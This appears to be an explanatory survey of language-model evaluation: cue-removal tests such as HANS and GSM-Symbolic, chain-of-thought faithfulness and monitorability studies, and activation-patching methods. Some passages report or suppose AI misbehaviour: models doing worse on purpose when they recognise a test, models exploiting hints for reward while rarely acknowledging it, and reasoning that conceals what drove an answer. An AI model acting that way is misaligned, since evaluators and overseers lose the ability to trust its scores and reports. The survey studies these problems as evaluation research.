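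BERT didn't always apply the rule. It was right on 39% of pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but on 0% of pairs that only swapped subject and object. McCoy and colleagues thought BERT could probably tell subject from object, because another study had found it good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires that distinction. They thought the training data probably hadn't shown how this knowledge applies to inference. So BERT's failure is good evidence that it followed the cue, but much weaker evidence about what it could have learned to do.

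They also retrained the models with 30,000 extra examples built like those in HANS, about 8% of the size of the original training set. Most of the models then did very well on HANS. To check whether the models had merely learned the templates, the researchers left some kinds of sentence out of the extra training and tested the models on those. BERT succeeded on some of them but got 0% on passive sentences whose hypothesis did follow. The extra training had still included many passive sentences whose hypothesis didn't follow, so the examples meant to break one cue may have taught BERT another, that a passive premise means the hypothesis doesn't follow.

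### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

HANS tested a specific suspicion. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested more generally whether models that do well on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K still do well when the details change. They turned 100 of the problems into templates in which names and numbers could vary, with conditions that kept the problems solvable, and generated 50 versions of each, or 5,000 in all. Changing a name should not change the answer, while changing a number usually changes the answer but not the steps that lead to it.

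GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models on grade-school math problems with the names and numbers changed, and most did worse than on the originals. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The paper also tested harder versions with extra clauses that affect the answer, and a set called GSM-NoOp with an extra clause that seems relevant but isn't. In one GSM-NoOp problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The small kiwis still count toward the total, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted five.

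| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models could not reason logically and instead tried to replicate steps from their training data. Their own results fit this hypothesis better for some models than for others. GPT-4o's score hardly changed with new names and numbers, and o1-preview did as well with two extra clauses as without them.

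Mirzadeh and colleagues found it striking that a model's score varied across the 50 sets of 100 problems. Desi Ivanova and two colleagues responded in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem independently, its score on a set will have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, without any change in how it reasons. The variation Mirzadeh and colleagues observed was generally no larger than such calculations predict.

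They also tested whether each model's change in score was statistically significant. Only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions, and Llama3-8b did significantly better. Two of these four results look doubtful because the original study's table gives Llama3-8b and Gemma-7b exactly the same scores on the new versions as their instruction-tuned counterparts, which may be a copying error. When they compared the models as a group, using two selections of seven, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

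Mirzadeh and colleagues had compared the 50 new scores with the original score as if the original were known exactly, and by that method most of the drops are significant. In a later version of the paper, they concede that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but say that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main point. The critics' approach seems better, because a score of 85% on 100 problems has a standard error of about 3.6 points, which is too large to ignore when the drop is five or six points. For the same reason, the lack of a significant drop doesn't show that a model's accuracy was unchanged.

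In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the test on 20 of the original models, all open-weight and under 30 billion parameters. Their statistical model allowed some templates to be harder than others, and they found a significant change for eight of the 20. They then used other prompts to look for the causes, which seemed to differ between models.

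For phi-2, the drop persisted when the researchers reworded the worked examples in the prompt, but disappeared when they asked the model to write a short program and let a computer run it. This suggests that the model set up the problems correctly but made mistakes in arithmetic. Gemma-2b did better when the prompt had it list the known quantities first, so it may have been losing track of what each number referred to. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation they found was that the models were replicating patterns from training. They present all of these as hypotheses that would have to be checked by examining the models' internals.

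### When the altered questions are harder

Much of this dispute is about whether the new problems were harder than the old ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues print an example template based on a problem with 62 toys in total, but the template allows only totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's total drop of 5.9 points on the benchmark, although the estimate covers only one template. Długosz and colleagues found that the new problems generally had larger numbers. When they allowed for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

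In the Bayesian example, a failed cue-reversed test lowered the probability of competence from 0.51 to 0.10 because a competent system would pass 90% of the time. If the altered questions were so hard that a competent system would pass only half the time, a failure would lower the probability only to about 0.36. A pass would still raise it to about 0.91.

An evaluator can estimate the added difficulty by giving the same questions to people. McCoy and colleagues did this for part of HANS. Online workers were right 76% of the time, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study, so HANS was harder. But the workers did about equally well whether or not the hypothesis followed (75% and 77%). If harder sentences explained the models' results, the models would presumably have struggled with both halves. Comparing the two halves is more persuasive than the overall human score, because what is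 hard for people may not be hard for a model, and vice versa.

Evaluators can also make a control edit that adds the same difficulty but leaves the cue intact. If padding a wrong option with ten words lowers a system's score, they can instead pad the right option with ten words to see whether the extra reading caused the drop.

Whether a mistake in arithmetic counts against a system depends on the claim being tested. Both sets of critics say that arithmetic slips are not failures of reasoning. But someone who wants to know whether a system can solve school mathematics problems should count them, because a wrong total is a wrong answer. Arithmetic and reasoning are also hard to separate. Długosz and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found larger numbers often disrupt a model's reasoning as well as its arithmetic, so handing the sums to a computer may not separate the two.

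### Irrelevant clauses and newer models

The larger numbers do not explain the results on GSM-NoOp, where the ICLR Blogposts reply confirmed that every model did significantly worse. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a March 2026 replication with GPT-4o and two more recent models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Because the original GSM-NoOp problems are not public, the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses for 1,000 problems, 945 of which were usable. These clauses misled all three models, and accuracy fell by about as much as in the original study.

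Then a different model, GPT-5.5, judged whether each clause was irrelevant and approved only 117 of the 945. One approved clause mentioned a discount for buying at least 50 anchors in a problem about fewer than 50. A rejected clause said that three of a basketball player's baskets were later found to be worth two points instead of three, which could well change the total. On the approved problems, the models' accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, a drop not distinguishable from zero.

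This is good evidence that many of the apparent failures came from unclear questions. People usually mention a fact because they think it matters, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the small kiwis should be left out of the count. Grice made this assumption of relevance central to his theory of conversation. The result for GPT-4o is especially strong evidence because the model was also in the original study, where it lost more than 30 points.

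But a language model did the filtering, and the same clauses may mislead both it and the models under test. If so, it would reject the problems those models get wrong. Another rejected clause gave last month's sale price, which a careful reader could probably ignore. Claude Opus, as a second judge, approved 36% of the clauses, and the drops on those were also indistinguishable from zero. This helps, but human judges would be better. With only 117 problems, the test could also easily miss a real drop of two or three points.

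So the large drops of 2024 are poor evidence about current models. But the replication covers only school mathematics, so it doesn't show how the same models would respond to altered questions in biology or law.

### Answers with two sufficient causes

Suppose two people throw stones at a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. The window would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so a test that removes one stone at a time suggests that neither stone mattered. An AI system's answer can also have two sufficient causes. The system may know that option C is right and also notice that C is the longest option, when either would be enough to make it pick C.

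Imagine two systems that both know every answer in the biology quiz. The first uses its knowledge and would consider the length of the options only if it were stuck. The second picks the longest option whenever one stands out, and uses its knowledge only when none does. Both score 100% with the length cue and 100% without it, so the measured effect of the cue is zero for both. When the cue points to a wrong option, only the first system answers correctly.

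An evaluator who only removes cues would therefore miss the second system's habit of following them, while one who only reverses cues would miss its knowledge, as could happen with Niven and Kao's balanced test. The Bayesian example has the same weakness because it treats competence and cue-following as mutually exclusive, when a system can have both. An evaluator can avoid these problems by using all four versions of the question.

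Even a cue-reversed question may not settle what caused the original answer. It shows which of the two influences has more effect when they conflict, but in the original question they agreed, so the system might have used either or both. To find out, someone would have to change a step inside the process, as with Lewis's censor.

### Cues that nobody thought of

An evaluator has to suspect a cue before removing it. McCoy and colleagues chose their rules by thinking about which shortcuts the training data would reward, so HANS would not have detected a system that relied on a different shortcut.

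New questions can remove cues that nobody has identified. If different people write a second biology quiz from scratch, they probably won't share every habit of the first group, and a system that relies on one of the missing habits will do worse. New questions also defeat simple memorisation, at least until they become public. Mirzadeh and colleagues mention GSM1K, a private set that copies the style and complexity of GSM8K to detect models that have overfitted to the original.

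However, the closer the new questions are to the old ones, the more cues they are likely to share. If the second group of writers also takes more care over right options, the longest-option system will pass both quizzes. Very different questions are less likely to share cues, but they may be harder or test something slightly different, which would make a lower score difficult to interpret. It therefore makes sense to use both kinds of change, because new questions can reveal a problem and controlled edits can then help to find its cause.

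Varying who writes the questions, where the material comes from and what format the answers take also helps, since a cue could explain a steady score only if it remained through all these changes. In the Bayesian example, this variation lowers the probability that an unlisted route passes every test. If the probability of its passing the second test were 0.3 instead of 0.9, for example, the final probability of competence would be about 0.83 instead of 0.66.

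### Models that recognise a test

A system might pass an altered test because it recognises the alterations. Once the templates are public, a developer can train on similar questions, as McCoy and colleagues did on purpose with HANS. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that some dependence between a model and its test data does not always invalidate conclusions about similar questions, but it can greatly widen the margin of error. The evaluator then needs either new templates or more questions to reach the same conclusion.

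A system might also recognise that it is taking a test even if it has never seen similar questions. A question with four lettered options, or a story about a man who picks 44 kiwis, looks more like an exam question than a request from someone who needs help. If the system behaves differently in exams, comparing the four versions of a question doesn't reveal this, because all four look like exam questions.

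An evaluator can treat the appearance of a test as one more cue and measure its effect in the same way:

P(correct | do(looks like a test)) − P(correct | do(looks ordinary))

For example, the evaluator could rewrite the kiwi problem as a message from a shopkeeper who is checking an order, with the same quantities and irrelevant detail. This works only if the rewriting removes the cues that the system uses, and the evaluator may not know what they are. Researchers can also look for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity.

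A system that does better when it recognises a test has the ability, but its score doesn't reliably predict what it will do for ordinary users. If a system deliberately does worse in tests, a failure is weak evidence that it lacks the ability, and changing the questions won't help if it recognises every version as a test.

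## Tests of the model's written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. For example, a model asked for 24% of 30% might write "0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072" and then answer 7.2%. Developers train some models, known as reasoning models, to write long chains of thought.

Reading a model's written steps is an easy way to check how it reached an answer, but only if the steps reflect what caused the answer. A person or another model can mark them. If the system taking the biology quiz wrote "C is the longest option, so I'll choose C", the evaluator would find the problem at once. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret models, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

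### Correct explanations and faithful ones

A model's written reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects what caused the model's answer. Reasoning can be correct without being faithful. Suppose a model picks C on a multiple-choice biology question because C is the longest option, but writes a correct account of cell division that leads to C. A biology teacher would give the explanation full marks, even though the biology in it had nothing to do with the choice.

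An explanation can also be faithful but incorrect. A system might get a stage of cell division wrong, reason from that mistake, and reach the correct answer, C, by luck. A teacher who marked the steps would catch this mistake but would miss the problem with the first system.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that writing the steps before the answer does not show that the steps produced it. A model could select C while processing the question and then write steps that fit. In the layer-by-layer study of length bias, the preference for the long option appeared before the model had written anything.

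### Adding a hint

An evaluator who doesn't know what caused an answer has nothing to compare the written steps with. The hint test solves this by supplying a cause. The evaluator asks a question in the ordinary way, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint is probably the reason, and the evaluator checks whether the steps mention it. Over many questions this gives a rate:

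faithfulness rate = switches that acknowledge the hint / all switches to the hinted option

If the model keeps its original answer after seeing the hint, the test provides no evidence about faithfulness. If it switches and mentions the hint, it has disclosed one real cause of its answer. If it switches and gives only other reasons, it has left out a real cause. A high disclosure rate is reassuring about the kinds of hint tested, but a model that always reports a professor's opinion might still never report that it favours long answer options.

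Miles Turpin and colleagues used an early form of this test in 2023. According to Lanham and colleagues, Turpin's team put worked examples in the prompt that biased the model towards a particular answer. The model gave that answer, but its written reasoning gave a different explanation and did not mention the examples. Young (2026) adds in *Lie to Me* that this happened on several tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult problems for language models.

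### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the steps

Other tests change the model's written reasoning steps but not the question. Lanham and colleagues, nearly all of them at Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran such tests on a 175-billion-parameter model using eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The model's reasoning averaged only about four sentences.

In the first test, researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. If the model gives the same answer with the last three sentences missing, it didn't need them to reach that answer. Those sentences may still accurately describe how it got there, just as a doctor who recognises a rash at a glance can afterwards list the features she recognised it by.

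The researchers also had a second model rewrite one sentence of the first model's reasoning so that it contained a mistake, then let the first model continue from there. One problem concerned an imaginary people, the Huhulians, of whom 30% own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The edit changed 24% to 20%. The model used the altered figure and got 6%, which was not among the options, then chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%, so the written steps did affect its answer.

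An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The option nearest to 6% was 7.2%, and if the model had chosen that, it would have seemed to ignore a mistake it had followed. A model could also notice the mistake and correct it without saying so.

The table gives results for four of the eight benchmarks. The last two columns are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the reasoning or inserted a mistake.

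| Benchmark | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On ARC Easy, the model hardly used its reasoning steps, presumably because it could answer without them. More surprisingly, the steps changed many answers on LogiQA but barely improved accuracy, so a model can depend on its reasoning even when that reasoning is poor.

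A changed answer shows that the model relied on the text, but not necessarily on its meaning. In principle, a model could encode information in punctuation or word choice that a human reader would miss. To test this, Lanham and colleagues had another model reword the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost every benchmark, which suggests that the benefit of writing steps did not come from the exact wording. They also replaced the steps with rows of dots to test whether the extra time to compute was enough to help the model, and found no gain in accuracy.

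On seven of the eight benchmarks, writing out reasoning steps changed the 175-billion-parameter model's answers less often than it changed the 13-billion-parameter model's. Lanham and colleagues suspected that a model relies less on its steps when it can already predict the answer confidently. This is a problem for evaluators, because the models most likely to be competent at a task may be the ones whose written steps have least to do with their answers.

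Researchers still use these tests. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts steps at different positions, deletes everything after them, and combines the results with measurements of the model's internal states.

### The 2025 Anthropic study and its replications

The best-known use of the hint test is in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. As Young describes it, they added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science. Besides the professor's opinion, the hints included a data tag containing the answer and code that seemed to come from the automatic grader. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, 39% of the time. Unfaithful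 reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so the models were not leaving out the hints merely to be brief. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

Later work suggests that these percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions with hints that pointed to wrong options, and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Depending on the model, the hint was acknowledged in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged it in 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier study, and that the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, counted more things as an acknowledgement.

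The choice of judge greatly affects the results. Young also classified the same cases with a keyword search, followed by a vote among three other language models when the search found nothing. This method gave DeepSeek-R1 94.8%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. Without an independent record of which responses were faithful, it is hard to say which figure is more accurate.

The models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that they acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as stolen from an answer key, but only 35.5% of those falsely presented as the model's own earlier answer. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young thinks the models suppress what they have recognised. The gap may instead arise because final answers are short and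 leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, an evaluator who sees only the final answer will miss most of the acknowledgements.

*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, tested 30 models, including several from 2026. Anthropic had written in documents accompanying its recent models that these models no longer used hints often enough for the test to be informative. In the replication, every Claude model tested still followed some hints, though newer ones did so less than older ones.

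The replication also found a problem with hints that point to the right answer. A researcher can count a model as having used such a hint only if it first got the question wrong without one. But models sometimes get these questions right on a second attempt with no hint, so a model that solved the problem itself on the second attempt would look as if it had followed the hint and concealed it. The typical model among the 30 acknowledged correct hints 34 percentage points less often than incorrect ones. The typical gap fell to 19 points when the replication left out every question that the model ever solved without a hint in repeated attempts, which suggests that some of the apparent concealment was probably models solving the questions themselves.

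The replication could not reproduce the figures for DeepSeek-R1. It got close to the published rate of acknowledgement when Claude 3 Opus, an older model, was the judge, but Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same transcripts as much more faithful. An automated system built at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the experiments, and the post reports about 85% confidence in its basic conclusions.

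Researchers also disagree about what it shows when a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such reasoning can still be faithful, because the explanation may be incomplete rather than false. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how this could happen. As a model reasons, it makes many small choices about which points to raise for or against each option, and a hint can bias those choices. Every step might then be true and contribute to the answer, so an evaluator checking the logic would find no errors, even though the text never mentions what biased the choices. This omission is serious for a claim of competence, because without the hint the model might have made an equally plausible case for another option.

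### Reasoning that has to be written out

The hints in these studies, such as "the answer is A", are so easy to use that a model has little need to write anything about them. METR argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that harder tasks are different, because if a model can do a task only by working through it in text, the text has to contain the work in some form.

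To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One gave the answer as the number of characters in a line of Latin plus 4,002. The questions were mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. Guessing was impractical because the model had to supply a whole number without options to choose from. A model that solved a problem when given a clue had therefore almost certainly used the clue. METR also estimated how well each model could work out each clue without writing anything, to identify the clues that required written steps.

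In 21,272 runs with clues of that kind, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue, and it was not sure of those three. METR's standard is looser than the Anthropic study's, because a model passes if it writes out the arithmetic from the clue, even if it claims to have seen the numbers in a dream. The models did not reliably meet the stricter standard, which requires them to acknowledge the clue, even when the clues were complex.

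For an evaluator, the looser standard may be enough. METR gave a second model the question and the reasoning, but not the clue, and asked it to judge whether the first model had solved the problem honestly. The second model detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the honest ones. These false alarms would matter where cheating is rare. If one run in 100 used a clue, only about 21% of the flagged runs would have used one (0.00993 / (0.00993 + 0.03762)).

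The experiment has limits. Models often ignored the clues, so METR used a rather unnatural prompt to encourage their use, which might also have made the models more open about using them. METR and a team of expert prompters tried to get the models to hide their reasoning, and METR reports that the results held up under this modest pressure. The three models it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, are now old.

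*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* found a similar pattern in newer models. They followed simple hints, often without disclosing it, but chose the answers suggested by complex hints hardly more often than expected by chance. Models differed widely in their undisclosed use of simple hints, which was 3 percentage points above the no-hint baseline for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 38 points above it for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

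Written reasoning is better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model could not have solved the problem without writing. If a model works through a long proof that it could not have produced otherwise, the steps are probably part of how it reached the result. Fewer questions meet this condition as models improve, because stronger models can answer more of them without written reasoning. Current models can presumably answer most biology quiz questions this way.

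METR's experiment is partly about monitorability, or how well an observer can detect some behaviour by reading the model's reasoning. Monitorability appears to be getting worse in some recent models. In the LessWrong replication, GPT-5 mentioned the hints it followed fairly often, whereas the newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more than most other models and rarely mentioned them. However, outsiders can see only a summary of the reasoning from newer Claude models and from all the GPT and Gemini models in the replication. If the summary doesn't mention a hint, they can't tell whether the model or the summariser left it out.

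### Correct answers from unintended rules

An evaluator can ask the model to state the rule behind its answer instead of reading its reasoning. Beger, Yi and colleagues did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), using ConceptARC, a set of 480 visual puzzles designed to be easy for people. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles test simple concepts such as inside and outside.

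The researchers gave the puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each model for a grid and a rule. They then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the demonstrations in an unintended way, and those that didn't fit at all.

With grids presented as text, o3 got 75.6% of the puzzles right, compared with 73% for people who saw pictures. But o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of its correct grids, while people did so for about 7% of theirs. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. The text version represents colours by arbitrary numbers, and Claude's rule was to find the rarest numbers and return the second smallest. This rule fits the demonstrations and happens to give the right answer, which makes it an example of the lucky success that Kim and Sosa discuss.

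When the models were given pictures instead of text, accuracy understated their grasp of the concepts rather than overstating it. Only 29.2% of o3's grids were correct, although 40.0% of its rules captured the intended concept. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place.

The true difference between o3 and people could well be smaller than 20 points, because roughly 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids were unclear or missing. If all of those had been unintended, which is an extreme assumption, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. The comparison is also uneven because the people never saw the number codes, so they could not have been tempted to use them.

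All of this assumes that the stated rules describe how the models produced their grids. Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the grid in over 90% of the cases they checked, for every model. A match is weak evidence of faithfulness when the grid is correct, because any rule that works would match it. It is much stronger evidence when the grid is wrong in exactly the way an odd rule predicts. The rules also varied between attempts. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times, a model's rule stayed in the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. A single rule may therefore help explain one answer without showing that the model has a stable ability.

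An evaluator can check which rule a model is using, without trusting the model's account of it, by making new grids on which the intended and unintended rules give different results. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) goes partway toward this by using programs to generate many examples of each puzzle. Even the best model it tested did not consistently solve all the test grids for a puzzle. Some of these failures may be slips in applying a good rule, as in the picture experiment, but a model that has the right rule and applies it reliably should solve all the grids.

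### Successful action and correct diagnosis

A model may also have to explain something about the world, such as why a program runs slowly, and then act on the explanation. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, scored the explanation and the action separately. In each of ten consecutive rounds, the main model, Claude Opus 4.5, looked at measurements, stated what it thought the problem was, chose a change and saw the result.

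In one task, the model tried to make programs run faster by changing how a compiler translated them, with only indirect measurements of what the hardware was doing. In the other, it adjusted the training of a small image classifier and had direct feedback on whether the training was going well.

| Task | Change improved the result | Diagnosis matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
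| Tuning a classifier | 60% | 90% |

If both rates cover the same attempts, at least 31% of the model's attempts to speed up programs succeeded even though its diagnosis didn't match (72 − 41). In one case it proposed a change to reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to wait for data from slower memory. The program ran at most about 1.3% faster, and the rate of cache misses stayed the same. When the model tuned the classifier, it correctly diagnosed that a new training method had made the process unstable, but its fix made the results considerably worse.

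The percentages are rough. A diagnosis counted as correct if the measurement it mentioned changed as predicted, which can happen by coincidence, and a correct diagnosis could be marked wrong because nobody measured the relevant quantity. The two tasks also differ in many ways besides how much the model could observe. In a smaller experiment on giving the model more feedback, average success was 20% to 33%, compared with 72% in the table. Still, the results give a reason to score actions and explanations separately, since neither score could have been predicted from the other.

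Chacón Sartori draws the stronger conclusion that the model's actions are not based on its explanations, but the two success rates cannot establish this. People often act on mistaken theories, and the model may have chosen its change to the program because it wrongly blamed cache misses. An evaluator could check by adapting the error test, replacing the model's diagnosis with a different one before it chooses an action and seeing whether its choice changes.

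## Tests that change the model's internal computation

A model's written reasoning may leave out what produced its answer, but researchers with access to the model can study its computation. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations change with the input, while the model's weights stay the same. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, each of the 12 layers computes 768 numbers per token, so each layer computes 4,608 numbers for the six tokens of "2+3+4=".

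Each layer adds its own contribution to what it receives from the layer before. If h is the list of numbers and F is the layer's computation, then after layer n

h(n) = h(n − 1) + F(h(n − 1))

Information from an early layer can therefore persist through many later ones. But the numbers that carry it, called activations, have no labels, and a single one often helps represent several unrelated things. An internal intervention changes some activations during a run to see what they cause, so the experimenter first has to work out which ones to change.

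### Information that the model does not use

Researchers usually search by probing. They record a model's activations on many inputs, then train a simple classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the input from those activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a story in which Maxi's chocolate is moved from a blue cupboard to a green one while Maxi is away. If a probe can predict where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it really is, the model has encoded the distinction that the story tests.

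That doesn't show that the model uses the distinction when it answers. A probe could probably predict the number of commas in each option from the activations of a system reading the biology quiz, but nobody would conclude that the system chooses its answers by counting commas. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, describe a similar gap in a simple agent that follows commands in a grid world. The agent interpreted each word accurately but failed on a new combination of words, even though combining its interpretations by the standard rule would have given the right result.

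A powerful probe can also work out the answer itself. If the activations preserve the whole quiz question, a large enough probe could learn some biology from its training examples and predict the right option, even if the model never worked it out. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe to predict arbitrary labels. If it learns those equally well, its success on the real property is little evidence about the model.

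*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) compared probing with intervention in a version of BERT trained on difficult inference problems, such as recognising that "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". BERT got 88% of the test problems right, compared with 46% for an older type of network. One step in these problems is working out how the objects of the two sentences are related. Probes could predict this relation from nearly every place the researchers examined in BERT, even after allowing for the probes' own ability to learn. But when the researchers changed the activations at those places, only a few affected BERT's answer in the way the relation should.

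### Copying activations between runs

The most common internal intervention is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. A researcher could use it to investigate where a model stores the information that leads it to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris".

1. The researcher runs the model on this sentence, the clean input, and records its activations.
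2. The researcher runs it on "The Colosseum is in", the corrupted input, for which "Paris" is unlikely.
3. The researcher repeats the second run but replaces the activations at one place with those from the first run.

The effect of the replacement is the share of the lost probability that it restores:

effect = (P(Paris | patched) − P(Paris | corrupted)) / (P(Paris | clean) − P(Paris | corrupted))

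If the probabilities are 0.68 for the patched run, 0.02 for the corrupted run and 0.90 for the clean run, the effect is (0.68 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 0.75. This is a form of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Here, changing the landmark is the cause, and the activations at the chosen place are the intermediate step.

Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are enough to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the answer depends on the activations they replace. If either of two parts of the model is enough on its own, like the two stones thrown at the window, restoring either one gives an effect of 1, but disrupting only one changes nothing. The effects of different parts therefore need not add up to 1, and an experimenter may have to change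 several parts together.

Patching can isolate a step that no edit to the question would change on its own. With the system that memorised the biology quiz, rewording a question to prevent recall may also make the question harder. An experimenter who had found the activations the system uses to recognise the question could suppress them without changing the wording. If the system still answered correctly, it would have another way of producing the answer, although it might still not be using knowledge of biology.

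Testing each part of a large model takes a separate run, so researchers often estimate the effects first and use patching to confirm only the most promising ones. In a 2022 study, Kevin Wang and colleagues examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Ann and Ben left, Ben gave the keys to". According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, they traced the answer, "Ann", to a network of 26 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

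### Comparing a model with an algorithm

Patching can show that some activations matter without showing what they represent. To test whether a model uses a particular method, Geiger and colleagues write the method down as an algorithm with named intermediate results and match each result to a part of the network. They make corresponding changes to the algorithm and the network, and compare the outputs. If the outputs agree for every such change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that preserves its causal structure.

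Suppose a model adds three numbers, and an experimenter hypothesizes that it starts by adding the first two. The base input is 2, 3, 4, and the answer is 9. The source input is 5, 1, 7, and its first two numbers add up to 6. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the model on the source, records the activations thought to hold the partial sum, and copies them into a run on the base. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now output 6 + 4 = 10.

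An output of 9 would suggest that the copied activations made no difference, and 13 would suggest that they held the complete sum. An output of 10 would be ambiguous, because the model would also produce it if the activations held the sum of the last two numbers, by adding 1 + 7 from the source to 2 from the base. If the last number of the source were changed to 9, the two hypotheses would imply different outputs.

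| What the copied activations hold | Output with source 5, 1, 7 | Output with source 5, 1, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the model uses | 9 | 9 |
| First number | 12 | 12 |
| Second number | 7 | 7 |
| Third number | 12 | 14 |
| Sum of the first two | 10 | 10 |
| Sum of the last two | 10 | 12 |
| Sum of the first and third | 15 | 17 |
| Sum of all three | 13 | 15 |

The same coincidence occurs in Geiger and colleagues' example, with base 1, 2, 3 and source 4, 5, 6, where 4 + 5 + 3 and 1 + 5 + 6 both equal 12. This is not a problem there, because their definition requires the outputs to agree for every pair of inputs.

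Real networks rarely meet that standard, so researchers report a proportion, the interchange-intervention accuracy:

accuracy = pairs on which the model and the algorithm give the same output / all pairs tested

Three numbers from 1 to 10 give 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of them. If the copied activations did nothing, the model would still match the algorithm by chance on the 6.7% of pairs whose partial sums are equal. Chance agreement is much more common when a task has only three possible answers, so the success rates that Geiger and colleagues report for BERT cover only pairs where the intervention should change the answer.

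A network can answer every question correctly and still score below 100% on interchange-intervention accuracy. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network with two true-or-false inputs, and so only four possible questions. The network answers all four correctly but scores 81.25%. The test covers 16 ordered pairs of questions for each of the algorithm's two intermediate results, and the network's output differs from the algorithm's in six of these 32 cases. Further training raises the score to 100% without changing any of the four answers, so no test question could distinguish the network before this training from the network after it.

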